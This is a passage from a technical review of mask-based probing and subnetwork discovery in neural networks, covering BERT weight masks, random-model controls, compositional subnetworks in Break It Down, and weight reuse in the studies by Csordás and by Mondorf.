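Another of their results supports Cao and colleagues' use of neuron masks. In a two-layer network, removing whole neurons is only as powerful as leaving the first layer random and training the second. Neither method can efficiently imitate even a single ReLU neuron, which outputs its weighted sum if positive and zero otherwise, whereas masking individual weights can. But BERT has many more layers, so the theorem doesn't settle how much a neuron mask could learn there.

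*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to transformers. An attention head determines which tokens to draw on by multiplying each token's vector by a query matrix and a key matrix and comparing the results. This comparison depends only on the product of the two matrices, so a mask can prune two random matrices until their product approximates the target's, without extra layers. The required width inside each head grows as d · log(H · d^(3/2) / ε), where d is the size of the input vectors and H is the number of heads.

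The proof doesn't show whether BERT is wide enough to hide a tagger among random weights, because it leaves a constant factor unspecified and covers transformers without normalization layers, while BERT has them. In an experiment with a small artificial task, the imitation's error halved for about every 12 dimensions added to the head. Otsuka and colleagues also learned masks for random networks with the design of GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token. On Wikipedia text, the best masked networks came close to trained ones. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) had already reported capable subnetworks in a smaller random transformer.

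### Masks instead of fine-tuning

Masks can also adapt a trained network to tasks it wasn't trained for. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) froze networks trained on ImageNet and learned a separate weight mask and output layer for each new task. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, one of the networks they tested. "Output layer only" is in effect a linear probe of the frozen network.

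| New task | Output layer only | Mask | Fine-tuning | Mask on random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kinds of bird | 29.97 | 18.41 | 17.17 | 66.24 |
| 196 kinds of car | 47.20 | 10.38 | 8.17 | 77.79 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 14.01 | 5.23 | 3.44 | 71.17 |
| Paintings by 195 artists | 44.40 | 28.67 | 24.40 | 64.74 |
| Sketches of 250 objects | 49.14 | 20.09 | 19.22 | 43.75 |

For cars, switching off 15.65 percent of the weights with a mask reduced the error from the linear probe's 47.20 percent to 10.38 percent. If we say the network already knew how to tell cars apart, we mean little more than that it could learn to do so with a mask. The sketches are stronger evidence against the claim that masks have low capacity, because a mask on a random network made fewer errors on them than a linear probe of the trained network. On the other four tasks the random network did much worse, so a mask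 also benefits a lot from trained weights.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, did the same for language, learning weight masks for BERT on 11 tasks, including tagging, name recognition, sentiment and reading comprehension. Even the output layer kept its random weights and was only masked. On every task the masked BERT came within 0.7 points of a fine-tuned one. Both tagged 97.7 percent of words correctly, and in name recognition they scored 94.5 and 94.6. RoBERTa, a related model, had one large gap. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the masked version scored 69.2 percent and the fine-tuned version 78.2.

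Their method takes about 9 megabytes (72 million bits) more storage than one fine-tuned BERT, for a mask that covers ten of the 12 layers. Cao and colleagues count only 42.5 million bits for all 12 layers because they treat every matrix as 768 by 768. Two of the six matrices in each layer are four times that size, so a mask over all six matrices in all 12 layers would take about 85 million bits.

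The masks still depended heavily on BERT's training. When Zhao and colleagues started the search with 95 percent of the weights switched off, performance was poor on all four tasks they tried, which they attribute to the loss of pretrained knowledge. But different random starting points gave different masks with similar performance, and masks for similar tasks also tended to differ. A successful weight mask may therefore be one of many, so it is risky to assume that the weights it keeps are where BERT performs the task.

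### What a random-model control can show

Defenders of mask probes can reply that theoretical capacity doesn't matter if each study measures how much of it the search actually uses. A study can measure this by repeating the search on a random copy of the model. This control also covers the output head, and it doesn't require deciding how many bits to count per parameter. This is a good reply, but the control only covers the kind of mask tested. Cao and colleagues ran their random-model control only with neuron masks and their bits experiment only on pretrained BERT, so they have no such control for the 72-bit mask or the weight mask.

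A low score on a random model may also mean that the search for a mask failed, not that the mask had little capacity. Mallya and colleagues and Ramanujan and colleagues both masked a random ResNet-50 to classify ImageNet photographs. Mallya's team reached 28.5 percent accuracy, even with a trained output layer. Ramanujan's team reached 61.7 percent without one, and 68.6 percent when the random weights in each layer differed only in sign. The two teams used different search methods, so the random weights can't explain the whole gap, but the results show how much one can underestimate a mask's capacity.

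The scale of the random weights also matters in transformers. Otsuka and colleagues got better masked models from random GPT-2 networks when they multiplied the query and key weights by about 2.8, but much larger factors made the results worse. So a random-model control gives a lower bound on what a mask can learn, which a better search or better random weights might raise.

A large gap between the trained and the random model is ambiguous too. On sketches, the mask's error was 23.7 points lower with ImageNet weights than with random ones, although nobody had trained the network to recognize sketches. The difference was 15.2 points when the task was to name the scene in a photograph, such as a beach or a bedroom. In both cases the trained weights were more useful for learning the new task, which may also explain BERT's gap in parsing.

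*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* ran a related control without an output head. The task was to continue a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The masked model had to reproduce the original model's predictions, and the mismatch was measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. All the methods compared came much closer to the original on the trained network than on a reset one. But when zeros replaced the outputs of deleted components, the mask could also reduce the mismatch on the reset network. Replacing them with outputs from an altered input weakened this effect but did not remove it. The study concludes that the mask is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist. A mask's capacity therefore depends on what replaces the deleted components as well as on the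 number of switches.

A control task with random tags would avoid some of these problems, because the search would use the same trained weights as in the real task. Cao and colleagues cite control tasks but did not run one on their masks. A control task would be especially informative for weight masks, whose 42.5 million bits give them ample capacity to memorize.

*Probing via Prompting* replaces the separate classifier with a learned prompt, so the answer comes from the language model itself. On five tasks, this extracted at least as much information as classifier probes. The study then pruned attention heads to find where the model stores each property, removed the most important heads, and measured how well the model still predicted words. The resulting mask needs no trained classifier on top, and removing the heads tests whether the model uses what those heads store.

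But the prompt also adds capacity, and its poor selectivity on random tags conflicts with the results of the study's other tests. A mask that passes a random-model control might likewise show poor selectivity on a control task.

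## Separate subnetworks for the parts of a two-part rule

Finding a subnetwork that tags words shows that BERT's weights contain a tagger, but not how a network divides up a task with several parts. In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues trained networks on rules with two parts, such as "one shape is inside the other and the two shapes touch". They then froze each network's weights and searched for one subnetwork per part. Removing a subnetwork often hurt performance on its own part more than on the other, but this effect was statistically significant in only 8 of 16 tests.

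### Four images, one exception

Lepori and colleagues call a network structurally compositional if it breaks a complex task into subroutines, solves each one in its own modular subnetwork and combines the results. They also consider that a network might instead match new inputs to learned templates. A template for the rule about shapes might respond to typical pictures of a small shape touching the inner edge of a larger one, without any weights devoted to touching or to being inside. Both kinds of network could solve every problem, so accuracy on the whole task can't be used to distinguish them.

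The image problems build on *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2022). Each problem has four images, three of which follow a rule, and the network has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. Lepori and colleagues combined three subroutines, Inside, Contact and Number (how many shapes there are), in pairs to make three tasks. In an Inside-Contact problem, three images might each show a small circle inside a square and touching its edge. The fourth image breaks the Contact half of the rule if its circle is inside the square but doesn't touch the edge, and the Inside half if its circle touches the square from outside.

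The language problems have four sentences instead of four images. Suppose the rule is that the subject and the verb are both singular:

- The baker near the boats sings.
- The nurse behind the trees waves.
- The guard near the car laughs.
- The pilots behind the house waves.

The last sentence is the exception because "pilots" is plural. The two subroutines a network needs to solve such problems in general are finding the number of the subject and finding the number of the verb. A second language task pairs a noun with a reflexive pronoun such as "himself" or "themselves".

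Zerroug and colleagues had already tested whether networks that learn a combined rule can also apply its parts. They took networks that scored above 80 percent on combined rules and tested them on the elementary rules without further training. Both a convolutional network and a vision transformer did worse on the elementary rules. Templates could explain this result, but so could separate machinery for each part, since the networks were trained only to give the combined answer. If the machinery is separate, a mask might expose one part by deleting the computations for the other.

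### What separate subnetworks should do

Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for each subroutine on problems that depend only on that half of the rule. These problems have the same format as the full task, so they don't require a new output layer. This removes one of the doubts about Cao and colleagues' study, in which a newly trained output layer could have computed part of the answer.

If the network is structurally compositional, the subnetwork for Inside should do better on Inside problems than on Contact problems. Ablating it should have the opposite effect, hurting Inside more than Contact. The same should hold for the Contact subnetwork with the roles exchanged. In an ideal case, the percentages of correct answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

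| Network | Inside problems | Contact problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inside subnetwork alone | 95 | 35 |
| Contact subnetwork alone | 35 | 95 |
| Everything except the Inside subnetwork | 40 | 90 |
| Everything except the Contact subnetwork | 90 | 40 |

The top half of the table is weak evidence that the network separates the two parts of the rule. Training selected the Inside mask for its accuracy on Inside problems, so we would expect it to do best on them, and a mask with enough capacity could achieve this even in a network that never separated the two parts. The bottom half is more informative because mask training does not optimize how the rest of the network behaves without the subnetwork.

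Both ablations are necessary. Suppose almost any damage impairs the Inside computation, so that removing either subnetwork leaves accuracy at 50 percent on Inside problems and 85 percent on Contact problems. The Inside ablation would then give the predicted result, even though removing almost any other set of weights would have had the same effect. The Contact ablation reveals the problem, because it also hurts Inside more. When each ablation mainly hurts its own part of the rule, neuroscientists call the pattern a double dissociation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes it as the gold standard for establishing modularity, because it shows that two functions rely on separable machinery and don't just activate different populations of neurons.

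Both predictions allow the two masks to share weights. For example, both subroutines need to find the shapes in an image and could use the same weights to do it. Lepori, Pavlick and Serre (2023) show such a case with *NeuroSurgeon*, their software for finding subnetworks, in a two-layer transformer trained on addition and multiplication. The masks for the two operations overlap almost completely in the first layer's MLP block and very little in the second layer's. If both masks include the shared weights, ablating either mask will damage both subroutines, which makes a dissociation harder to detect.

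### A mask that hardens during training

Lepori and colleagues trained their millions of switches by continuous sparsification, which Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019) introduced in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*. Unlike the random gates that Cao and colleagues used, this method involves no random draws.

Each weight gets a trainable number s, and the mask multiplies the weight by σ(β · s), where σ is again the sigmoid function. The search minimizes the loss on the subroutine's problems plus the usual penalty on what the mask keeps:

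L(f(x; w ⊙ σ(β · s)), y) + λ · (σ(β · s₁) + … + σ(β · sₙ))

The temperature β starts at 1 and rises during training. It multiplies s here, whereas the temperature of Cao and colleagues' random gates is a divisor, so a higher β makes the mask sharper. Savarese and colleagues raise it exponentially. If its final value is 200, it reaches about 14.1, the square root of 200, halfway through training. Three values of s then give these masks:

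| s | Mask at β = 1 | Mask at β = 14.1 | Mask at β = 200 | Final switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.670 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 0.488 | 0.330 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.550 | 1 |

At the start, every weight passes through at about half strength, and small changes in s change the mask only slightly, so gradient descent can compare many combinations. By the end, most weights are fully on or fully off. A last step replaces the sigmoid with a strict rule that keeps a weight if s is positive and removes it otherwise. The mask values for the first two weights in the table barely change, but the third goes from 0.55 to 1, so the final network can differ from the trained one if many values of s stay close to zero.

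Raising the temperature also gradually stops the search. At s = 0.05, the slope of the mask with respect to s is about 3.1 halfway through training and 0.009 at the end. If a weight's s is clearly positive or negative by then, it will hardly change again. For this reason, Savarese and colleagues advise against raising the final temperature without limit, although they got better accuracy with 200 than with 50.

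Continuous sparsification is more consistent than random sampling. With sampled masks, the same input can give very different outputs from one training step to the next, which makes it harder to tell whether keeping a particular weight helps. After training, the researcher also has to choose one fixed mask, which may behave differently from the masks sampled during training. Savarese and colleagues measured how many of the weights in ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, each method could remove while staying within two percentage points of the original accuracy. Continuous sparsification removed 94.4 percent, and the random gates of Louizos and colleagues removed 13.6 percent. Simply deleting the smallest weights removed 80 percent, so the random gates did unusually badly in this test.

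That comparison came from the inventors of the winning method. It also trained the network's weights along with the mask, so it doesn't show that random gates are equally poor at finding subnetworks in frozen models. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) provides more direct support. It applied continuous sparsification to the activations of frozen transformers whose weights a compiler had written to perform four simple operations on strings, such as copying and reversing. It was known in advance which neurons implemented the operations, and the mask recovered all of them. Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, but the test shows that the search can find the right neurons when a clear set exists.

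### Convolutional networks and BERT-Small

Lepori and colleagues report results for two convolutional image networks, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and for BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT. They also tried vision transformers but excluded them because they failed to learn the tasks. Zerroug and colleagues had also found that a vision transformer did worse than a convolutional network. When they trained networks from scratch on all their rules together, with 1,000 problems per rule, ResNet-50 reached 59.2 percent and a vision transformer of similar size reached 31.4 percent. With 10,000 problems per rule and earlier training on unlabelled images, the two networks reached 93.1 and 81.6 percent. The exclusion probably has more to do with how much data vision transformers need than with whether they could be structurally compositional, but it leaves only convolutional networks as evidence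 from images.

Some of the networks remaining in the study also had trouble with the combined rule. One answered only 75.9 percent of its problems correctly, which is far above guessing but doesn't show what it had learned. It might have detected one half of the rule reliably and the other half only in easy cases.

The masks generally found subnetworks that did better on their own subroutine than on the other one. Ablating these subnetworks often produced the opposite pattern, as predicted, in both image networks and in BERT-Small. Lepori and colleagues conclude that models often solve subroutines in modular subnetworks, which one can remove while the others keep working. "Often" is fair, since eight of the 16 ablation tests were significant at the 0.05 level. The 16 tests cover three image tasks on two networks and two language tasks on one, with two subroutines per task. If there were no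 effect anywhere, about one test in 16 would be significant, so the effect is very unlikely to be pure chance, but it is far from universal. Because a double dissociation requires two successful ablations, the eight significant results can amount to at most four double dissociations.

Number-Contact gave mixed results. In two of three models, the Contact masks for this task were larger than the Number masks, which makes it less likely that the results were mixed because removing a very small subnetwork did too little damage to measure. Another possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that Number depends on Contact. To count the shapes in an image, a network has to decide whether two touching outlines are one shape or two. If so, removing the weights for Contact would also hurt Number, and the network could be modular without showing a double dissociation.

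*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) cites *Break It Down* alongside an earlier finding that networks mostly don't reuse subnetworks across tasks, and calls the evidence on functional modularity mixed. The 16 ablation tests alone would support that description.

### How large the subnetworks are

In BERT-Small, the masks cover 12,845,056 weights, which equals the number in the matrices of all four layers plus one more 512-by-512 matrix. The smallest subnetwork keeps 24,805 weights, about 0.2 percent of the total, and the largest keeps 5,134,758, about 40 percent.

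The search settings are a more likely cause of the 200-fold difference in weights than the subroutines, which give no reason to expect it. Savarese and colleagues found that the starting value of s, which is the same for every weight, strongly and consistently affects how many weights the mask keeps, while the penalty strength and the final temperature matter much less. If s starts just below zero, the search removes a weight unless training on the task raises its s above zero, and if s starts just above zero, the search keeps the weight unless training lowers its s below zero. The size of a subnetwork is therefore a poor measure of how much of BERT-Small a subroutine occupies.

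A subnetwork's size also affects how surprising an ablation result is. If removing 0.2 percent of the weights breaks one subroutine and leaves the other intact, the subnetwork is quite specific to the first. Removing 40 percent will probably do a lot of general damage, so the evidence then depends entirely on how much more one subroutine is impaired than the other.

Even the sparsest masks can store a lot of information. With the efficient code for sparse masks, specifying which 24,805 weights to keep takes about 260,000 bits, and specifying the largest mask takes about 12.5 million. The answer to a four-way choice takes two bits, so the smallest mask could in principle store the answers to 130,000 problems. Stored answers don't help with new problems, but a mask with this much capacity might also learn something that generalizes to them. The evidence therefore has to come from the ablations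 and controls, because a subnetwork could succeed on its own subroutine through what the mask learned.

### Pretraining and the second word

Lepori and colleagues compared networks trained on the rules from scratch with networks that had been pretrained first. Pretraining made the predicted pattern more consistent in BERT-Small but had no consistent effect in the image networks.

One plausible reason is that a language model has to track whether nouns are singular or plural to predict words, so BERT-Small may already have had separate machinery for number before it saw the odd-one-out problems. Pretraining on images creates less need to detect whether one outline lies inside another. But the language and image models also differ in architecture, pretraining tasks and the rules they had to follow. The study tested only one language model on two closely related language tasks, so it can't show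 which difference matters.

The language results are also hard to interpret because the subject is always the second word of the sentence, as in the four examples above. A network could therefore get the subject's number by checking whether the second word is plural, without identifying the subject. This shortcut would also avoid the usual source of error in such sentences, another noun between the subject and the verb ("the pilots behind the *house*").

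The shortcut is harmless for the question that Lepori and colleagues ask, which is whether a network handles the two halves of a rule in separate weights (structural compositionality). "The second word is singular" and "the subject is singular" would serve equally well as one of the subroutines. However, these sentences provide no evidence that BERT-Small has a subnetwork for grammatical subjects. Sentences such as "Yesterday the pilots behind the house waved" would distinguish the two subroutines, because their second word is "the" rather than the subject.

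### The same search on random weights

Random networks also contain capable subnetworks, so Lepori and colleagues repeated the analysis on random versions of ResNet-50 and BERT-Small, though not of Wide ResNet-50. They found subnetworks for the subroutines there too, but ablating these did not produce the predicted pattern. They take this difference as support for their results on trained networks, although trained and random networks did not differ significantly in three of the result panels.

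The ablation half of this control is easy to pass. A network with random weights has not learned the rule, so it should be close to guessing on both subroutines before and after the ablation. The ablation therefore has little chance of reducing one ability more than the other. The control does rule out some trivial errors, such as a flaw in the scoring that makes the ablated subroutine look worse in any network. But it can't show whether a flexible mask could produce a selective ablation effect in a trained network that has no separate subnetworks. Testing that would require controls within the trained network, such as removing random subnetworks of the same size or training masks on an arbitrary division of the problems into two groups.

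The choice of mask settings is a further weakness. Lepori and colleagues tried several settings for each search and kept those that gave the largest ablation effect on validation data, a set of problems reserved for such choices. This biases the search toward finding modularity. If a network had no real modularity and the measured effect varied around zero across settings with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best of 20 settings would still show an effect of about nine points on average.

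How serious this is depends on where the variation comes from. If it comes from the particular validation problems, the nine points will largely disappear on new test problems, and the procedure is safe. If different settings produce masks that really differ in their side effects, the chosen mask will keep its advantage on new problems. The result then shows that some mask separates the two subroutines, but not that a typical mask does, and the typical mask is arguably more relevant to a claim about how the network is organized. Choosing the settings by accuracy on the subroutine would have avoided the problem, because the ablation effect would not have influenced the choice.

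The random networks used the settings chosen for the trained networks, with no search of their own, so the comparison is between the best of several attempts on trained networks and a single attempt on random ones. Those settings may also suit random weights badly. The best masks that Ramanujan and colleagues found on random networks kept a large share of the weights, while a starting value chosen for a trained network might leave far fewer. A fair control would give the random networks the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them. This might not change the outcome, because a random network has little performance to lose, but without it the size of the difference between trained and random networks is hard to interpret.

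### What deleting weights can miss

The masks set every removed weight to zero, which can influence which parts the search finds. When Mondorf and colleagues masked activations, replacing the removed ones with zeros produced subnetworks that matched the full model less well than replacing each with its average value. The two methods also selected noticeably different neurons, even when both subnetworks performed well. Zeroing a weight is a smaller intervention than zeroing a whole activation, but it can also push later layers into states that never occur in normal use. Comparing the damage to the two subroutines corrects for this effect only if both are equally sensitive to it.

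Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make a broader objection to learned masks, without singling out *Break It Down*. If a weight is irrelevant to a computation, removing half of it should be as harmless as removing all of it. Mask training never checks this, because it only requires the network to work with all the rejected weights removed together. Suppose two rejected weights are 3 and −3 and always receive the same input. Their contributions cancel, so the mask can drop both without any loss. But halving only the first leaves a contribution of −1.5 times the input, which might ruin the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues think learned masks are very unlikely to survive partial removals chosen to do harm, and conclude that the subnetworks are unlikely to reflect how the model computes.

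This is a prediction about such masks, not a measurement of them, and the standard is demanding. Bushnaq and colleagues designed their own method to meet it and tested that method on a language model with 67 million weights. After about 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination of partial removals, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, which is extremely large. For *Break It Down*, the objection applies mainly to the claim that a subnetwork is *the* mechanism for a subroutine. Ablating the subnetwork still hurts one subroutine more than the other, however the rejected weights would behave under partial removal.

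Masks can also miss modularity. A mask keeps or removes individual weights, so it works best if different jobs use different weights. But two computations can use all the same neurons and still be separable, if each depends on its own combination of them. Saha and colleagues showed this in small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For two tasks with nothing in common, they scored the strength of the double dissociation, accounting for unwanted damage to the other task. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they removed separate groups of neurons and up to 0.47 when they removed separate directions in activation space. In another type, removing separate groups of neurons was enough for a score of 0.59.

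A weight mask is more flexible than removing whole neurons, because it can cut some of a neuron's connections and leave others. It still can't isolate a direction spread over many neurons if both subroutines need the same connections to compute that direction. Some of the eight ablation tests without a significant effect, including those for Number-Contact, may therefore come from networks that separate the two subroutines in a way that a mask over single weights can't isolate.

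## Whether subnetworks are reused and can be combined

A network that needs the same operation in two places could learn it once and reuse it, or learn it twice. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to add two pairs of numbers and found that the networks used largely separate weights for the two sums. Later studies joined subnetworks found in separate searches, and some of the combinations performed tasks that neither part could perform alone. Such combinations are weak evidence about how the original model works, because joining two subnetworks can also destroy abilities that one of them had.

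### A mask without half-open gates

Csordás and colleagues learned masks over single weights. Each weight gets a trainable number l, its logit. Every training step draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

The noise in this formula is the difference between two draws from a Gumbel distribution, hence the name Gumbel-sigmoid. The mask value b is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The chance that b is 1 is σ(l) at any temperature τ, so the study sets τ to 1. For example, a weight with l = 0.5 has a 62 percent chance of being on. If U₁ is 0.3 and U₂ is 0.6, s is 0.41 and the weight is off for that step. If the values of U₁ and U₂ are swapped, s is 0.80 and the weight is fully on.

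Rounding s to 0 or 1 brings back the problem that on-off switches cause for gradient descent. The straight-through estimator avoids it by writing the mask value as

b = stop(round(s) − s) + s

The two s terms cancel, so b is exactly 0 or 1. But the gradient calculation treats everything inside "stop" as a constant and uses only the slope of the last s. At s = 0.41 that slope is 0.24, so the task loss can still change l while the weight is off. The gradient is approximate, but every training step runs a real subnetwork, whereas random gates and continuous sparsification leave some weights at partial strength. Csordás and colleagues wanted to avoid partial strengths because a mask that can rescale weights might change the function the network computes.

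The search starts with a 90 percent chance of keeping each weight, and a penalty on the sum of the logits lowers these chances. To set the penalty, the researchers first train a mask on the network's full task. They raise the penalty until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it a little. This is safer than the procedure in *Break It Down*, which chose settings by the size of the ablation effect.

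### Adding, multiplying and adding twice

The study looks for two properties. Specialization means using different weights for very different functions. Reuse means using the same weights for the same function wherever the network needs it. A network can have either property to some degree, and can have one without the other.

Two measures describe how much two masks overlap. Intersection over union divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in the smaller mask, so it reaches 1 when the larger mask contains all of the smaller one.

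The choice between intersection over union and intersection over minimum matters for the first experiment, in which networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that specified the operation. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if every addition weight were also a multiplication weight, intersection over union would be only 1/3.8, or 0.26, while intersection over minimum would be 1. A low intersection over union can therefore reflect only a difference in size, and Csordás and colleagues relied mainly on ablation instead.

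In both the feedforward network and the LSTM tested, the masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them. Sharing in the input and output layers is unsurprising because the two operations have the same inputs and outputs. The study's evidence for specialization is that the masks shared less in the hidden layers.

The second experiment tested whether networks reuse a subnetwork. Networks received four numbers a, b, c and d and had to output a + b and c + d, again modulo 100. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs but used the same operation and range of numbers, so one subnetwork could compute both if the network learned to send each pair to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the researchers removed one subnetwork.

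| Network | Removed subnetwork | Its own function | The other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13 | 69 |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17 | 20 |
| LSTM | Addition | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2 | 1 |
| Feedforward | First sum | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | Second sum | 21 | 92 |
| LSTM | First sum | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | Second sum | 2 | 99 |

Addition and multiplication depend on each other's weights much more than the two additions do. In the first experiment, only one of the four ablations, removing addition from the feedforward network, left the other operation mostly working. In the second experiment, every ablation left the other operation mostly working. The networks therefore came closest to a double dissociation in the second experiment, where an efficient design would have shown none. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on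 whether two functions have the same inputs and outputs than on whether the functions are similar.

They checked that their search could detect shared weights, because a search that always found separate weights would give the same result. They copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the two pairs. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

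Describing the networks as containing two adders may be too simple. Removing the first subnetwork also removes the first pair's input and output connections, so the first sum would fail even if the hidden layers could still compute it. When the researchers removed only its hidden weights and left the input and output layers unmasked, the networks got both sums right about 90 percent of the time. Other hidden weights can therefore compute the first sum. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the networks contain a collection of redundant subnetworks, but the test can't show whether spare weights or the second adder computed the first sum.

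The networks also had spare capacity, and the finding that they didn't reuse an adder may apply mainly to such networks. The share of weights common to addition and multiplication changed as networks grew, and networks too small for their task tended to share more. Another network learned to recognize handwritten digits under a series of pixel scramblings. It shared less than 20 percent of its weights between scramblings while free weights remained, and sharing rose only after they ran out.

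Csordás and colleagues' explanation is that reuse requires routing. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to convert both pairs of numbers to the same format and send each result to the right output. It must learn this routing with the same kind of weights that do the arithmetic. Learning addition twice may be easier when the two sums are unconnected.

A standard transformer has to duplicate some subnetworks because each layer has its own weights. One layer can do both multiplications in a · b + c · d in parallel, but in a · b · c the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer.

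### Commands, mathematics and a reply

The study then examined whether the lack of reuse explains neural networks' well-known poor performance on new combinations of familiar elements. SCAN is a collection of artificial commands for the network to translate. For example, "jump twice" should become "JUMP JUMP". In one version, the training set contains "jump" only by itself but other verbs in many combinations, and the test set consists of combinations with "jump".

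A network trained on that version might fail only because it never saw "jump" in a combination. To rule this out, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on commands of every kind, so that the weights could handle all of them. They then froze the weights and trained a mask on the restricted set. This set illustrates every rule, including the one for "twice", so a mask that preserves general rules should still handle "jump twice". But accuracy on the test combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights for the output "JUMP". The researchers infer that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules.

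They found the same pattern in transformers trained on five kinds of problem from the Mathematics Dataset, including sorting, derivatives and linear equations. Masks trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones, although the same mathematical rules apply to both. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy problems.

The SCAN result is compatible with a network that has a single general rule for "twice". Such a network would still need weights that connect "jump" to that rule. The restricted training set never uses those connections, so the penalty encourages the search to delete them. The drop in accuracy shows that combinations with "jump" need additional weights, but these could connect "jump" to a shared rule rather than form a separate copy of it.

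Lepori and colleagues raise the related objection that Csordás and colleagues trained masks for subsets of the data and never searched for a subroutine, such as a general "repeat" operation that turns "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues searched for subroutines and often found them, which they present as evidence of structural compositionality.

This is a good objection to the conclusions from SCAN and the Mathematics Dataset. A mask for a whole training set combines everything its examples need, so part of it could be general even if the whole mask fails on new examples. One could address the objection directly by training a mask on commands with "twice" and several verbs, then testing it on a verb left out of the mask's training.

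The reply does not affect the double-addition result, where each mask targeted exactly one operation and the networks still used different weights for the two sums. *Break It Down* didn't test this kind of reuse either, because the same network processes all four images in a problem, which builds in reuse across images, and each subroutine has only one role in the rule. Lepori and colleagues also leave open how structural compositionality relates to success on new combinations. A network could have a separate subnetwork for each part of a rule and still learn the same part again for another rule.

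### Circuits for editing strings

Mondorf and colleagues chose operations that have more in common than addition and multiplication. They trained a transformer with 58 million weights to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols, including these six:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
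| shift | B C D A |

The other four operations take two strings and either join them, in one order or the other, or delete one of them. For each operation, the researchers froze the model and used continuous sparsification to learn a mask over the activations of its attention and MLP blocks. An activation keeps its normal value for the current input where the mask is 1, and a fixed average replaces it where the mask is 0. The researchers call the part of the model that is kept a circuit. The search rewards circuits whose predictions match those of the full model and penalizes the number of activations they keep.

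The fixed averages come only from examples of the circuit's own operation, so they may carry information about which operation to perform. This could explain why the copy circuit went on copying whatever the command was. When the command was "swap", its predictions scored 0.64 out of 1 for closeness to the full model's over the whole string. But copying and swapping give the same symbols in the middle of a string, and at the positions where the right answers differ, the score was 0.01.

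Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union between 0.20 and 0.30, and for reverse, swap and shift it was between 0.36 and 0.42. For comparison, two masks that each keep a random 20 percent of activations have an expected score of 0.04/0.36, or 0.11. At 40 percent each, it is 0.16/0.64, or 0.25. Larger circuits therefore score higher by chance. The largest circuit keeps 39 percent of the activations, and Mondorf and colleagues think that more complex operations need more of the model. But circuit size also depends on the penalty, and they used one ten times weaker for the two-string operations than for the others. For repeat, weakening the penalty that much enlarged the circuit from 19.9 to 32.4 percent of the activations.

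The copy circuit is the smallest and lies mostly inside the others. The echo, repeat and swap circuits can also copy, but the copy circuit can't do their tasks. This is consistent with the model reusing a copying mechanism, but the evidence is indirect because the study doesn't remove the copy circuit to see whether the other operations fail.

### Unions that gain and lose abilities

Mondorf and colleagues combined two circuits by taking the union of their masks, which keeps every activation that either circuit keeps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for several unions.

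| Circuits | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo | 6 | 0 | 78 |
| repeat, reverse | copy | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| swap, repeat | reverse | 27 | 12 | 56 |
| swap, repeat | repeat | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| swap, reverse | shift | 7 | 0 | 33 |
| swap, reverse | reverse | 27 | 96 | 45 |
| reverse, echo | echo | 0 | 93 | 6 |

Some of the low scores in the single-circuit columns probably come from short strings. For instance, swap and reverse give the same answer for strings of two or three symbols, so a circuit that only swaps will get some reversals right.

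The 78 percent on echo is the most impressive result. Echo is not a combination of repeating and reversing, although Mondorf and colleagues see the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. Repeating A B C and then reversing the result gives C B A C B A, while echo should give A B C C. They suggest that adding one circuit shifts the other's activations into a region where the model can perform a task it already knows, but that this makes it somewhat worse at the original task.

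A simpler possibility is that a union produces echo because it restores more of the full model than either circuit alone. The full model gets 99.9 percent of echo problems right, and with more activations free to respond to the input, the word "echo" in the command may have more influence. One could test this by adding randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit, as many as the reverse circuit adds. If those also produced echo, the gain would have nothing to do with reversing.

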